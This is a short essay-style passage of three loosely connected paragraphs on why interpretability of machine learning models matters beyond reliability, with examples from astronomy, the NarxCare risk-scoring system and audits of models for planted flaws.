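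Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers should trust opaque machine learning only when other methods provide independent checks, and that astronomers with such checks have little need for interpretable models. If they are right, interpretability could help most where independent checks are missing, for example when a model makes a prediction that nobody can yet test. But interpretability tools are also hardest to validate in those cases, because nobody knows the right answer.

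However, people may undervalue explanations if they treat interpretability only as evidence of reliability. Learning that NarxCare is usually right would not have helped the woman it flagged. To contest the decision, she needed to know that her pets' prescriptions had contributed to it. Schmidt and Blatt doubt, for ethical reasons, that reliability can replace explanation in every sensitive use.

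Judging interpretability only by how much it improves audits also means comparing it with prompting on a task where prompting currently does better. A laboratory that only wanted to find planted flaws could reasonably stop using sparse autoencoders. But audit scores do not measure whether anyone understands how the model works. Engineers might understand only one of two face recognition systems that do equally well in every test. If they knew that the one they understood relied on the shape of the mouth, they could predict that it would have trouble with masks before testing it on masked faces.
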